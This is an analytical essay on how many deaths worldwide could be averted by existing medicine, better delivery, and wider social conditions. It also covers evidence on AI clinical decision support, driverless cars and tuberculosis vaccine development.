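An error in the cause of death changes the avertable share only if treatment would avert a different fraction of deaths from each of the two causes. If a fraction x of all deaths is recorded under cause A but belongs under cause B, correcting the error changes the avertable share by x × (b − a), where a and b are the fractions of deaths from A and B that treatment would avert. Suppose five million deaths listed under heart disease in GBD were really caused by infections, and treatment would avert 40 per cent of heart disease deaths and 60 per cent of infection deaths. Correcting the error would raise the estimate of avertable deaths by one million, or less than 2 per cent of all deaths.

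Estimates for broad groups of causes are therefore fairly reliable. Even if GBD had wrongly attributed five million deaths to noncommunicable diseases, those diseases would still cause two thirds of all deaths. Cardiovascular disease causes 8.6 million more deaths than cancer, a gap far larger than the likely error in either figure. Estimates of years of life lost are also more reliable than estimates of the causes of death, since a newborn loses the same number of years whether the cause was infection or preterm birth.

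Estimates for a single treatment are much less reliable. In Mozambique, a treatment that halved newborn deaths from infection would avert 13 per cent of newborn deaths according to the uncorrected figures and 29 per cent according to the corrected ones. For a treatment that halved deaths from preterm birth, the correction lowers the share from 14.5 to 6 per cent. The correction changes which treatment would avert more deaths, so a health ministry that used the uncorrected figures could choose the wrong one.

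The problem also affects rich countries and adults. GBD's interval for dementia deaths is so wide that a year's delay in a complete cure could mean ten times as many deaths at the upper end as at the lower end, even if AI were certain to find the cure.

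## How many deaths would existing medicine prevent if everyone received it?

Some people die because nobody knows how to treat their disease, and others because a known treatment did not reach them. To estimate how many are in each group, researchers compare each country's death rate at each age with the lowest rate any country has achieved. Present knowledge and wealth could already prevent the deaths above that lowest rate. The deaths that would remain are roughly those that only new science could prevent.

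### Comparing countries with the lowest death rates

Let Nₐ be the number of people of age a, mₐ their death rate, and fₐ the lowest death rate achieved anywhere at that age. The excess is Σ Nₐ × (mₐ − fₐ). The calculation for an invented country of ten million people looks like this:

| Age | People | Deaths per 1,000 | Lowest rate per 1,000 | Actual deaths | Deaths at lowest rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
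| Under 5 | 1.0 million | 15 | 1 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| 5 to 69 | 8.5 million | 5 | 2 | 42,500 | 17,000 | 25,500 |
| 70 and over | 0.5 million | 70 | 40 | 35,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| **All ages** | **10 million** | | | **92,500** | **38,000** | **54,500** |

About 59 per cent of the deaths are excess, including nearly all of those among small children but under half of those among people aged 70 and over. This share applies only to the first year, because the people saved would grow older and yearly deaths would climb again, even if the country kept the lowest rates.

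If sub-Saharan Africa had the same death rates as the high-income countries at every age, its age-standardised death rate would fall by 61 per cent.

*The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*, by Chang, Stevens and colleagues, defines the frontier as the lowest mortality rates and avoidable mortality as the excess over them. According to the published version, *The economic value of reducing avoidable mortality* (2024), fast but plausible progress would only halve the worldwide gap between projected and frontier life expectancy by 2050.

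Comparing single causes of death is harder, because doctors in different countries record the same illness differently. Suppose two countries each have 100 deaths per 100,000 people from diabetes and heart disease together. Doctors in one record 30 as diabetes and 70 as heart disease, while doctors in the other record 10 and 90. Taking the lowest figure for each disease gives 10 + 70 = 80, which neither country has achieved. *The economic value of reducing mortality due to noncommunicable diseases and injuries* (Verguet, Bolongaita and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the tenth percentile of countries' rates instead of the minimum. It includes only countries with good death registers and at least five million people, and scales the results to fit the lowest rates for all causes combined.

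The main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't separate the effects of health care from those of income and habits. Countries with the lowest death rates tend to have good hospitals, but also clean water, safer roads and enough food. Some of the 25,500 excess deaths between ages 5 and 69 in the invented country could be road deaths or lung cancers in smokers, which doctors could do little to prevent. Verguet and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound and do not suggest that every country should aim to close it.

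Rich countries have excess deaths too. *Missing Americans* estimates that 622,534 fewer people would have died in the United States in 2019 if its death rates had matched the average of 21 other wealthy nations. The United States has ample medical knowledge, so the gap must come mostly from how Americans live and what care they receive.

The lowest rates can also understate what existing medicine could do, because no country uses it perfectly. *Causes and extent of avoidable mortality across the european union* reports that in 2022 Romania had 215 deaths per 100,000 people from conditions that timely care can treat, while Sweden, which shared the lowest rate, still had 59.

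### Deaths that better health care would avert

To isolate the effect of health care, researchers divide avoidable deaths into amenable deaths, which good care would avert once someone is ill, and preventable deaths, which public health measures such as tobacco control would avert by keeping people from falling ill. *Spatial Differences in Avoidable Mortality Across 581 European Districts, 2002–2019* gives pancreatic cancer and Alzheimer's disease as examples of conditions in neither group.

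*Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) applied this division to 137 low- and middle-income countries. It used 2016 GBD data on 61 conditions, and for most of them counted only deaths before age 75. It compared case fatality in these countries, the share of people with a disease who die of it, with the average in 23 high-income countries with strong health systems.

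Suppose that 100,000 people in a country have heart attacks in a year and 20,000 of them die. In the reference countries, heart attacks are 80 per cent as common, and 8 per cent of patients die. Matching those countries' prevention would avoid 20,000 heart attacks and 4,000 deaths. Matching their care for the other 80,000 patients would reduce deaths from 16,000 to 6,400. Under this method, 4,000 deaths are preventable and 9,600 are amenable, and the remaining 6,400 would happen even in a country with a good health system.

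Kruk and colleagues counted 19.3 million deaths from all 61 conditions. Of these, 7.0 million were preventable and 8.6 million were amenable, meaning that better care could have averted them. The other 3.7 million would have occurred even at the reference rates. The world had roughly 55 million deaths a year at the time, so better care in these countries could have averted about 16 per cent of them, and care and prevention together about 28 per cent. The full number of avertable deaths would be larger, because the study left out rich countries, most deaths at 75 and over, and diseases such as lung cancer and dementia.

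The estimate of 8.6 million depends on two choices. First, Kruk and colleagues deducted preventable deaths before counting amenable ones. Without that deduction, good care for all 100,000 patients in the heart attack example would avert 12,000 deaths instead of 9,600, and the worldwide figure would rise to 13.3 million. Second, they compared poorer countries with rich ones. When they compared them with China, Cuba, Costa Rica and Chile instead, amenable deaths fell to 5.6 million. That may be the better guide to what a country could achieve without first becoming rich.

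#### Poor care and no care

Of the 8.6 million people whose deaths health care could have prevented, 5.0 million had used health services but received poor care, and 3.6 million had received no care. Lack of care accounted for 36 per cent of the 3.0 million such deaths in South Asia and 52 per cent of the 2.0 million in sub-Saharan Africa.

This split is less certain than the total. Nobody records how often people die when they get no care, so Kruk and colleagues assumed a case fatality near the top of the range for the region. Their data on who uses care were also crude. They counted someone with a chronic condition such as diabetes as a user if that person had visited any health facility in the past year, for any reason. For cancer, they had data on cancer care itself, which may partly explain why they attribute 84 per cent of amenable cardiovascular deaths to poor care but only 11 per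 cent of amenable cancer deaths.

Still, poor care remained the larger cause in every alternative calculation they tried, and India's experience suggests that access alone can achieve little. A programme there has paid women to give birth in health facilities, and more than 50 million have done so. Kruk and colleagues cite studies that found the payments did not improve the survival of mothers or newborns. Many of the births took place in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications.

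*Global health 2050*, a more recent report from the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, sets a target instead of counting amenable deaths. It argues that any country that chooses to can cut its people's chance of dying before 70 to half the 2019 level by 2050. Most of the gain would come from controlling 15 conditions, eight of them infectious or maternal. In the last decade, eight of the 30 most populous countries, including Bangladesh and Tanzania, progressed fast enough to reach the target if they kept up that pace. The Commission also assumes continued scientific advance, so its forecast doesn't measure what existing medicine could do alone.

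### Children, newborns and mothers

The case for better delivery is strongest for young children. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before age five in 2024, 2.3 million of them in their first month. GBD's figure of 1.63 million deaths from neonatal disorders is lower because it excludes newborns who died of other causes. Complications of preterm birth caused 36 per cent of newborn deaths, and complications during birth 21 per cent. Among children aged 1 to 59 months, malaria caused 17 per cent of deaths, pneumonia 16 per cent and diarrhoea 12 per cent. Far fewer mothers die, about 240,000 in 2023 based on GBD's figures.

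High-income countries have 10 per cent of the world's births but only 1 per cent of deaths of children under five. If every country had had the high-income death rate in 2024, about half a million young children would have died instead of 4.9 million, a reduction of roughly nine-tenths. But much besides medicine helps children survive in rich countries, and the medicine includes intensive care that many countries can't yet afford.

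#### What cheap treatments could do

Jones, Steketee and colleagues (2003) asked the narrower question of how many children would survive if poor countries delivered only the treatments and preventive measures they could realistically provide to nearly everyone. They studied the 42 countries where 90 per cent of child deaths occurred in 2000, and chose 23 measures with at least limited evidence that they reduce deaths. These included breastfeeding, bed nets treated with insecticide, measles vaccine, and oral rehydration therapy, a drink of water, sugar and salts for children with diarrhoea.

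For each country, they estimated how many deaths would be prevented if coverage of each measure rose from its current level to 99 per cent, or 90 per cent for exclusive breastfeeding, using the effects on deaths found in earlier studies. Oral rehydration therapy reached only 20 per cent of the children who needed it, and treated bed nets reached only 2 per cent.

Several measures can save the same child, so Jones and colleagues applied each one only to the deaths that the others had not prevented. If bed nets prevent half of malaria deaths and drugs prevent 60 per cent, the two together prevent 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 80 per cent, whichever is counted first. Adding up the separate effects of all 23 measures would have given 9.6 million deaths prevented, almost every death in the study.

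| Cause of death | Deaths under five in 2000 (millions) | Deaths prevented (millions) | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn disorders | 3.2 | 1.7 | 55% |
| Diarrhoea | 2.1 | 1.9 | 88% |
| Pneumonia | 2.1 | 1.3 | 65% |
| Malaria | 0.9 | 0.8 | 91% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.3 | 0.2 | 48% |
| Measles | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Other causes | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| **All causes** | **9.7** | **6.0** | **63%** |

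Counting only the measures with strong evidence lowers the share to 57 per cent. Most of the difference comes from newborns, for whom the evidence was weakest. When Jones and colleagues assumed that any one measure saved fewer children, the total did not change much, because the other measures could then save some of the children it missed.

The calculation assumes that a treatment works as well for the last child reached as it did in the studies, which seems optimistic given what Kruk and colleagues found about poor care. On the other hand, Jones and colleagues left out emergency obstetric care, longer gaps between births, and vaccines against rotavirus and pneumococcus that researchers were still assessing.

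The 63 per cent figure is for the year 2000 and is probably too high for the same measures today. Newborns made up a third of child deaths then and make up nearly half now, but that change alone would lower the figure only to about 61 per cent. Wider coverage matters more, because the deaths that nets and vaccines now prevent are no longer among those left to avert. Between 2000 and 2024, the death rate among children aged 1 to 59 months fell by 75 per cent for diarrhoea and 41 per cent for malaria, while the death rate from prematurity among newborns fell by only 30 per cent.

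#### New technologies or fuller use of old ones

*Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact* (Leroy, Habicht and colleagues, 2007) examined grants for research on child deaths from two funders, which *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* identifies as the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation. Ninety-seven per cent of the grants were for new technologies. The paper estimated that these could reduce child deaths by 22 per cent, a third of what full use of existing technologies could achieve.

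The estimate covers only the technologies these funders were supporting at the time. Advanced AI might invent much better ones, so 22 per cent is not an upper limit on what new science could do for children. New technology can also make delivery easier. A vaccine that needs one dose instead of three, or can be stored without refrigeration, could reach children whom the old one missed. But full use of existing technologies is an equally demanding assumption, and two decades later the world is still far from it.

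### Slower progress and cuts in health aid

Deaths under five can rise or fall by hundreds of thousands a year without any change in medical knowledge. The under-five death rate fell by 3.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015, but by only 1.5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2024. UNICEF projects 27.3 million deaths under five from 2025 to 2030 if current trends continue. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from UN IGME, the UN group that produces the estimates, puts newborns at nearly 13 million of these deaths. If all countries reached the average death rates of high-income countries, there would be 17.4 million fewer deaths. That is just under two-thirds of the projected total, a smaller share than nine in ten, presumably because countries would take several years to reach those rates.

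The slowdown began before donor governments cut aid budgets in 2025, as Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) points out. The UN's death estimates end in 2024, so they don't measure the effect of the cuts. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) warns that changes in development funding are putting programmes for mothers, newborns and children under growing pressure. The projection of 27.3 million deaths extends earlier trends. If cuts raised that number by 5 per cent, another 1.4 million children would die by the end of 2030.

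The actual effect of the cuts will be hard to measure because they have also disrupted data collection. The cuts affect the same children that AI might help, and a new malaria drug would save fewer of them if the clinics that should hand it out had closed.

### AI in clinics

AI could also help deliver existing medicine, most directly by improving health workers' decisions. If the estimates by Kruk and colleagues are right, a tool that averted only a tenth of the deaths from poor care would save 500,000 people a year. Slowing the development of such tools would then mean more deaths, even if AI never discovered a drug.

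The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training treat most patients. Penda and OpenAI developed AI Consult, a tool that reads the officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics (Devex, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*). Many errors in primary care do no lasting harm, so fewer errors may not lead to a similar reduction in illness or death.

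*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

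Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The tool did improve the diagnoses and treatment plans in the officers' notes. It cost four US cents per patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics.

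The trial was far too small to compare deaths, because only six patients died in the two groups combined. Even if the tool had prevented a quarter of deaths, the groups would have been expected to differ by less than one death. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest effects on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also included few of the people most at risk of dying. It excluded emergencies, and only 1.5 per cent of patients were over 55, although a third of the amenable deaths that Kruk and colleagues counted were cardiovascular.

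Current models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, which is now old. But bad advice doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent.

A correct diagnosis does not always lead to treatment either. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17 per cent in the AI group and 24 per cent in the other group started treatment. A clinical officer interviewed in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* says AI Consult helped her notice a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and prescribed medicine, but the child may still need surgery.

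## Which deaths depend on income, infrastructure, safety and peace?

Many deaths depend mainly on conditions outside health care. A clinic can treat a child for diarrhoea, for example, but it can't supply the clean water that would have prevented the illness. In the table below, the figures for water and air pollution are WHO estimates for 2019 and 2021 respectively, and the rest are GBD estimates for 2023.

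| Problem | Deaths a year | Cause or risk? | What lowers deaths now | What new science could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe water, sanitation and hygiene | 1.4 million | Risk | Chlorinated water, toilets, handwashing | Better vaccines against gut infections |
| Air pollution | 6.6 million | Risk | Cleaner fuels, filters on power stations | Cheaper clean energy, better heart and lung drugs |
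| Undernutrition | 290,000 as a cause, far more as a risk | Both | Food, breastfeeding, therapeutic feeding | Higher-yielding crops |
| Road crashes | 1.3 million | Cause | Helmets, seat belts, lower speeds | Driverless vehicles |
| Falls | 860,000 | Cause | Balance training, safer homes | Drugs against bone and muscle loss |
| Drowning | 290,000 | Cause | Fences, childcare, swimming lessons | Little |
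| Suicide | 767,000 | Cause | Bans on the deadliest pesticides, treatment for depression | Better psychiatric drugs |
| Homicide | 436,000 | Cause | Policing of the most violent places | Better trauma surgery |
| War and terrorism | 159,000 | Cause | Peace settlements, peacekeeping | Better trauma surgery |

### Counting each death once

Adding up the rows of this table would count some deaths twice, because deaths from risks also appear under causes such as stroke. Only deaths from injuries (4.9 million, including some types not in the table) and nutritional deficiencies (0.3 million) can be counted without overlap. Together they make 5.2 million, or about 9 per cent of all deaths.

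*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) calculates the deaths due to each risk from estimates of how many people face it, how much it raises their chance of each disease, and what the safest level of exposure would be. If half a population breathes air that raises the risk of a fatal stroke by 40 per cent, the share of stroke deaths due to the air is (0.5 × 0.4) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.4), or one in six. The total also depends on which diseases researchers include. The latest round of the study added dementia to the effects of fine particles, so the estimated harm from pollution can rise even if the air stays the same.

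About a million of WHO's 1.4 million deaths from unsafe water and hygiene are from diarrhoea, which WHO doesn't count among the effects of air pollution, so the two risks together account for between 7.6 and 8.0 million deaths. Adding the 5.2 million gives a rough total of 13 million for all these problems, over a fifth of the world's deaths. Including undernutrition would raise the total, since WHO links it to nearly half of deaths under five, but many of those children die of diarrhoea or pneumonia and may already be counted. The 13 million can't be added to the deaths that new drugs might prevent, because a better heart drug would save some of the people whom polluted air would otherwise kill.

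### Where science can substitute

Rotavirus vaccine prevents many severe cases of diarrhoea without any change to the water supply, but it protects against only one of the many germs that cause it, and it works less well in poor countries than in rich ones. Treating the water acts on many germs at once. Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023), in *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*, pooled randomised trials and found that water treatment lowered young children's odds of dying by roughly a quarter. Chlorine is cheap and has been used to treat water for over a century, so lack of scientific knowledge is not the main obstacle.

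Progress has been fast without advanced AI. The GBD risk study measures harm in healthy years lost to illness and early death. Adjusted for age, the harm from unsafe sanitation fell by 54 per cent between 2010 and 2023, from unsafe water by 51 per cent and from poor child growth by 45 per cent. The harm from injuries fell by only 16 per cent.

The most useful science for preventing deaths from air pollution may be outside medicine. Cheap solar panels and batteries can replace coal, which prevents illness even in people who never see a doctor. Similarly, therapeutic peanut paste lets families treat many severely malnourished children at home instead of in hospital. But a siege keeps both the paste and better crops from reaching a town.

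Falls are the injury most open to a medical solution. Our World in Data notes that death rates from falls rise especially steeply with age, so a drug that kept bones and muscles strong could prevent many of these deaths. Many drowning victims, by contrast, are small children who wander into ponds or rivers, and they need a fence or an adult watching them.

A safer environment can prevent many suicides. Sri Lanka banned its most toxic pesticides one after another, and its suicide rate fell by about 70 per cent between 1995 and 2015. People who attempt suicide on impulse are much more likely to survive if the poison within reach is less toxic. Chemists can help by developing safer pesticides, but governments have to ban the old ones.

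Medicine can also make violence less deadly. Harris, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *Murder and Medicine*, argued that the United States would have had several times as many homicides in the 1990s without the improvements in emergency care since 1960. But surgery can't help where fighting has closed the hospitals. The figure of 159,000 deaths from war and terrorism also leaves out people who died of hunger or disease because of a war.

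### Driverless cars

Road crashes are the only type of injury that AI already acts on directly. The best evidence comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five US urban areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

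| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury in a collision at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Because there were only three serious crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025.

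The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes, while Waymo must report even minor ones, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not check other companies' crash rates, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

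Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes from all the US operators and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66 per cent of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap.

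This doesn't undermine the main result, because Jang compares how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell, by 82 per cent. Empty miles do reduce the benefit per trip. If 40 per cent of a fleet's miles were empty, it would drive 1.67 miles for each mile with a passenger, and a 95 per cent reduction per mile driven would become about 92 per cent per mile with a passenger.

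#### What the figures show about deaths

None of these comparisons measures deaths separately. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only three or four deaths if humans had driven the distance that Waymo's cars have covered. Waymo has instead simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than a count of real deaths, but the fall in serious injuries makes a large fall in deaths likely.

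The results apply only to the kind of driving Waymo's cars have done. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that the cities in an earlier version of the data had little snow. In November 2026 California ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", a decision Waymo said followed encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

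#### Countries with the most road deaths

About nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO, and more than half of the world's victims are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. High-income countries have about 100,000 road deaths a year. If driverless vehicles prevented 90 per cent of these, they would avert 90,000 deaths a year, or 0.15 per cent of deaths worldwide from all causes.

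Extending the benefit to other countries would be much harder. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. A family that can afford only a motorcycle won't soon buy a driverless car, and software trained in Phoenix would have to handle unmarked roads, animals and overloaded trucks. The large reductions in injuries to pedestrians and motorcyclists do suggest that driverless buses and trucks could protect people who never ride in them. But a helmet already lowers a motorcyclist's risk of dying in a crash by about 40 per cent, at a tiny fraction of the price.

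### Does wealth or knowledge lower mortality?

If these deaths are mainly due to poverty, economic growth should reduce them, but scholars have long disputed by how much. The physician Thomas McKeown argued that better living standards, especially better food, did more than medicine to lower death rates in England and Wales, where deaths from tuberculosis fell steeply long before doctors had a drug for it. Critics such as the historian Simon Szreter gave more credit to public health measures, including clean water and sewers.

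Samuel Preston's *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975) compared life expectancy with income per head across countries in the 1900s, 1930s and 1960s. In each period, life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and much more slowly among rich ones. It also rose over time at every level of income, so people in the 1960s lived longer than people in countries with the same income per head had in the 1930s.

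Life expectancy can therefore rise because a country gets richer and moves along the curve, or because the curve itself moves. To separate the two, Preston estimated how much life expectancy would have risen if incomes had grown but the curve had stayed where it was in the 1930s. Income growth accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the worldwide gain. The rest had other causes, probably including vaccines, antibiotics and malaria control.

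Later studies divided the credit differently. *Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) found that a 10 per cent rise in income lowers child mortality by 2 to 4 per cent in the long run, and that slow growth in the 1980s led to more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone. *Measuring Country Performance on Health* (Wang, Jamison and colleagues, 1999) attributed 17 per cent of the fall in child mortality between 1960 and 1990 to income, 38 per cent to women's education and 45 per cent to new knowledge and its use. *Increased educational attainment and its effect on child mortality in 175 countries* (Gakidou, Cowling and colleagues, 2010) credited women's education with half the reduction in child deaths between 1970 and 2009.

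They disagree partly because they study different periods and outcomes, but also because nobody measures knowledge directly. Researchers usually treat it as whatever improvement remains after they have accounted for everything else. In a simple version, the fall in the logarithm of child mortality is

β × (rise in log income) + γ × (rise in years of schooling) + remainder.

Suppose child mortality halves, a fall of 0.69 in its logarithm, while income rises by 60 per cent and women gain three years of schooling. With β = 0.3 for income and γ = 0.08 for schooling, income explains 20 per cent of the fall and schooling 35 per cent, leaving 45 per cent unexplained. A researcher who leaves out schooling will find a larger effect of income, because richer countries usually have better schools. If this raises the estimate of β to 0.5, the researcher will attribute 34 per cent of the same fall to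 income and 66 per cent to "knowledge".

Better data would also not fully separate the effects of income, schooling and new knowledge, because income pays for schools and schooling helps mothers use new knowledge. If a child survives diarrhoea because her mother learned about rehydration at a school that economic growth paid for, all three deserve credit, and any division between them is partly arbitrary. The safest conclusion is that poor countries can greatly reduce deaths before they become rich, but that new knowledge helps most where people have the schooling and public services to use it.

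### Would growth from AI remove these deaths?

AI might also save lives by making people richer. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that developing countries could aim for 20 per cent annual growth with AI's help, though he is less confident about this than about AI's ability to invent new treatments.

Pritchett and Summers estimate that a 10 per cent rise in income lowers child mortality by about 3 per cent. At that rate, doubling income would lower child mortality by 19 per cent, and halving it through income alone would require a tenfold rise in income. Such a rise would take 34 years at 7 per cent growth and 13 years at 20 per cent. New medicines and better schools would make child mortality fall faster.

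The result depends heavily on who gets the growth. Suppose two countries have equal populations, one with an income of $1,000 per person and the other with $50,000, and AI raises their combined income by 10 per cent. If the rich country gets all of the gain, its income rises by about a tenth and its child mortality falls by 3 per cent. If the poor country, where most of the child deaths occur, gets all of it, its income rises sixfold and its child mortality falls by 42 per cent. Without deliberate redistribution, the first outcome seems closer to what would happen, at least initially, because rich countries own most of the companies, chips and data centres. AI could even slow growth in some poor countries if it replaced the factory and call-centre work through which other countries have become richer.

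Some of these deaths would remain even if everyone became richer. South Korea is rich but has one of the highest suicide rates in the world. Road deaths often rise as people buy their first motorcycles and cars, and fall only later, when their country builds safer roads and enforces speed limits. Wars depend on what governments and armed groups choose to do, and greater wealth can pay for more weapons.

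## Which infectious diseases still lack an effective vaccine or cure?

Infections killed about 8.2 million people in 2023. Roughly half of these people died of diseases that had an effective vaccine or treatment, and most of the rest died of diseases that medicine could partly protect against. Few died of an infection that doctors can neither prevent nor treat.

The table groups the death counts from *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* by how well existing medicine works for people who receive it in time. An infection appears under "effective" if a vaccine or treatment prevents most deaths. HIV is in this group, although it has no vaccine or cure, because daily drugs let most people with the virus live nearly as long as anyone else.

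| Infection | Deaths in 2023 (thousands) | Vaccine | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective vaccine or treatment** | **3,955** | | |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1,107 | For some causes | Rehydration, sometimes antibiotics |
| Tuberculosis that standard drugs can treat | 910 | Weak in adults | Cures about nine in ten |
| HIV/AIDS | 833 | None | Lifelong drugs, no cure |
| Malaria | 670 | Partial, wears off | Cures nearly everyone treated early |
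| Measles, whooping cough, typhoid | 342 | Effective | Varies |
| Acute viral hepatitis | 93 | Effective for types A and B | Varies |
| **Partial protection** | **3,659** | | |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2,501 | For some causes | Antibiotics for bacteria, little for most viruses |
| COVID-19 | 798 | Partial, wears off | Partial |
| Meningitis | 259 | For the main bacteria | Antibiotics, often too late |
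| Drug-resistant tuberculosis | 101 | Weak in adults | Less reliable drugs |
| **All other infections** | **556** | Varies | Varies |

The last row includes rabies and tetanus, which have excellent vaccines, as well as viral brain infections that doctors can do little about. Even if medicine could have saved nobody in this row, these deaths would be only 7 per cent of the total. Some of the viruses that cause pneumonia also have no vaccine or drug, but nobody has a good count of the deaths they cause.

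### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025, according to WHO figures (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). This total includes people with HIV, whom GBD counts separately. Treatment succeeds in 88 per cent of cases (UN News, 2025, *TB cases fall for first time since pandemic*), and WHO estimates that it has saved about 86 million lives since 2000 (Wang, 2026, *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*).

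Tuberculosis patients have to take antibiotics for months, and many of those who die are diagnosed too late or never. Spending on prevention, diagnosis and treatment reached $6.6 billion in 2025, 30 per cent of the yearly target for 2027. WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025) cites models in which long-term aid cuts lead to up to two million extra deaths between 2025 and 2035.

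A good tuberculosis vaccine could protect people whom clinics never find. The only existing one, BCG, dates from 1921. It protects small children against the most severe forms, but it does not reliably protect adults against tuberculosis of the lungs, the form that spreads. *Challenges in developing new tuberculosis vaccines* cites a model in which a vaccine with 60 per cent efficacy prevents 17 million cases in low-income countries by 2050 if given to adolescents and adults, but only 0.89 million if given to infants.

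#### Why a tuberculosis vaccine is hard to make

For many vaccines, the level of antibodies in the blood predicts who will stay healthy. Researchers call such a measurement a correlate of protection, and they can use it to compare ten versions of a vaccine in a few hundred volunteers within months and drop the weak ones.

*Advancing Tuberculosis Vaccination* (Zhang, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) explains that tuberculosis has no known immune measurement that reliably predicts whether a vaccine will protect someone. The bacterium multiplies inside macrophages, the immune cells that normally destroy microbes, and can lie dormant there for years. Controlling it takes several kinds of immune cell acting together in the lung, but most trials measure cells in the blood. Researchers long relied on interferon-gamma, a signalling protein that activates macrophages, as a measure of protection. People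 who can't make or respond to it are very vulnerable to tuberculosis, but a strong interferon-gamma response after vaccination doesn't reliably predict protection. The vaccine MVA85A produced the desired immune response in infants but didn't protect them.

Developers must therefore wait for people to fall ill, and few do. In the main trial so far, 0.6 per cent of unvaccinated adults developed tuberculosis each year, although all of them carried the bacterium. At that rate, a placebo group of 10,000 people would have about 60 cases a year.

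#### The leading candidate

The candidate vaccine M72/AS01E combines two proteins from the tuberculosis bacterium with an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. *Phase 2b placebo-controlled trial of M72/AS01E candidate vaccine to prevent active tuberculosis* tested it in 3,573 infected adults without HIV in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia. After an average of 2.3 years, 10 vaccinated people and 22 people on placebo had developed tuberculosis of the lungs, an efficacy of 54 per cent. After three years, efficacy was 49.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.1 to 74.2 per cent, according to *Safety and immunogenicity of investigational tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E–4*. The vaccine probably works, but with so few cases its true efficacy could be close to zero or above 70 per cent.

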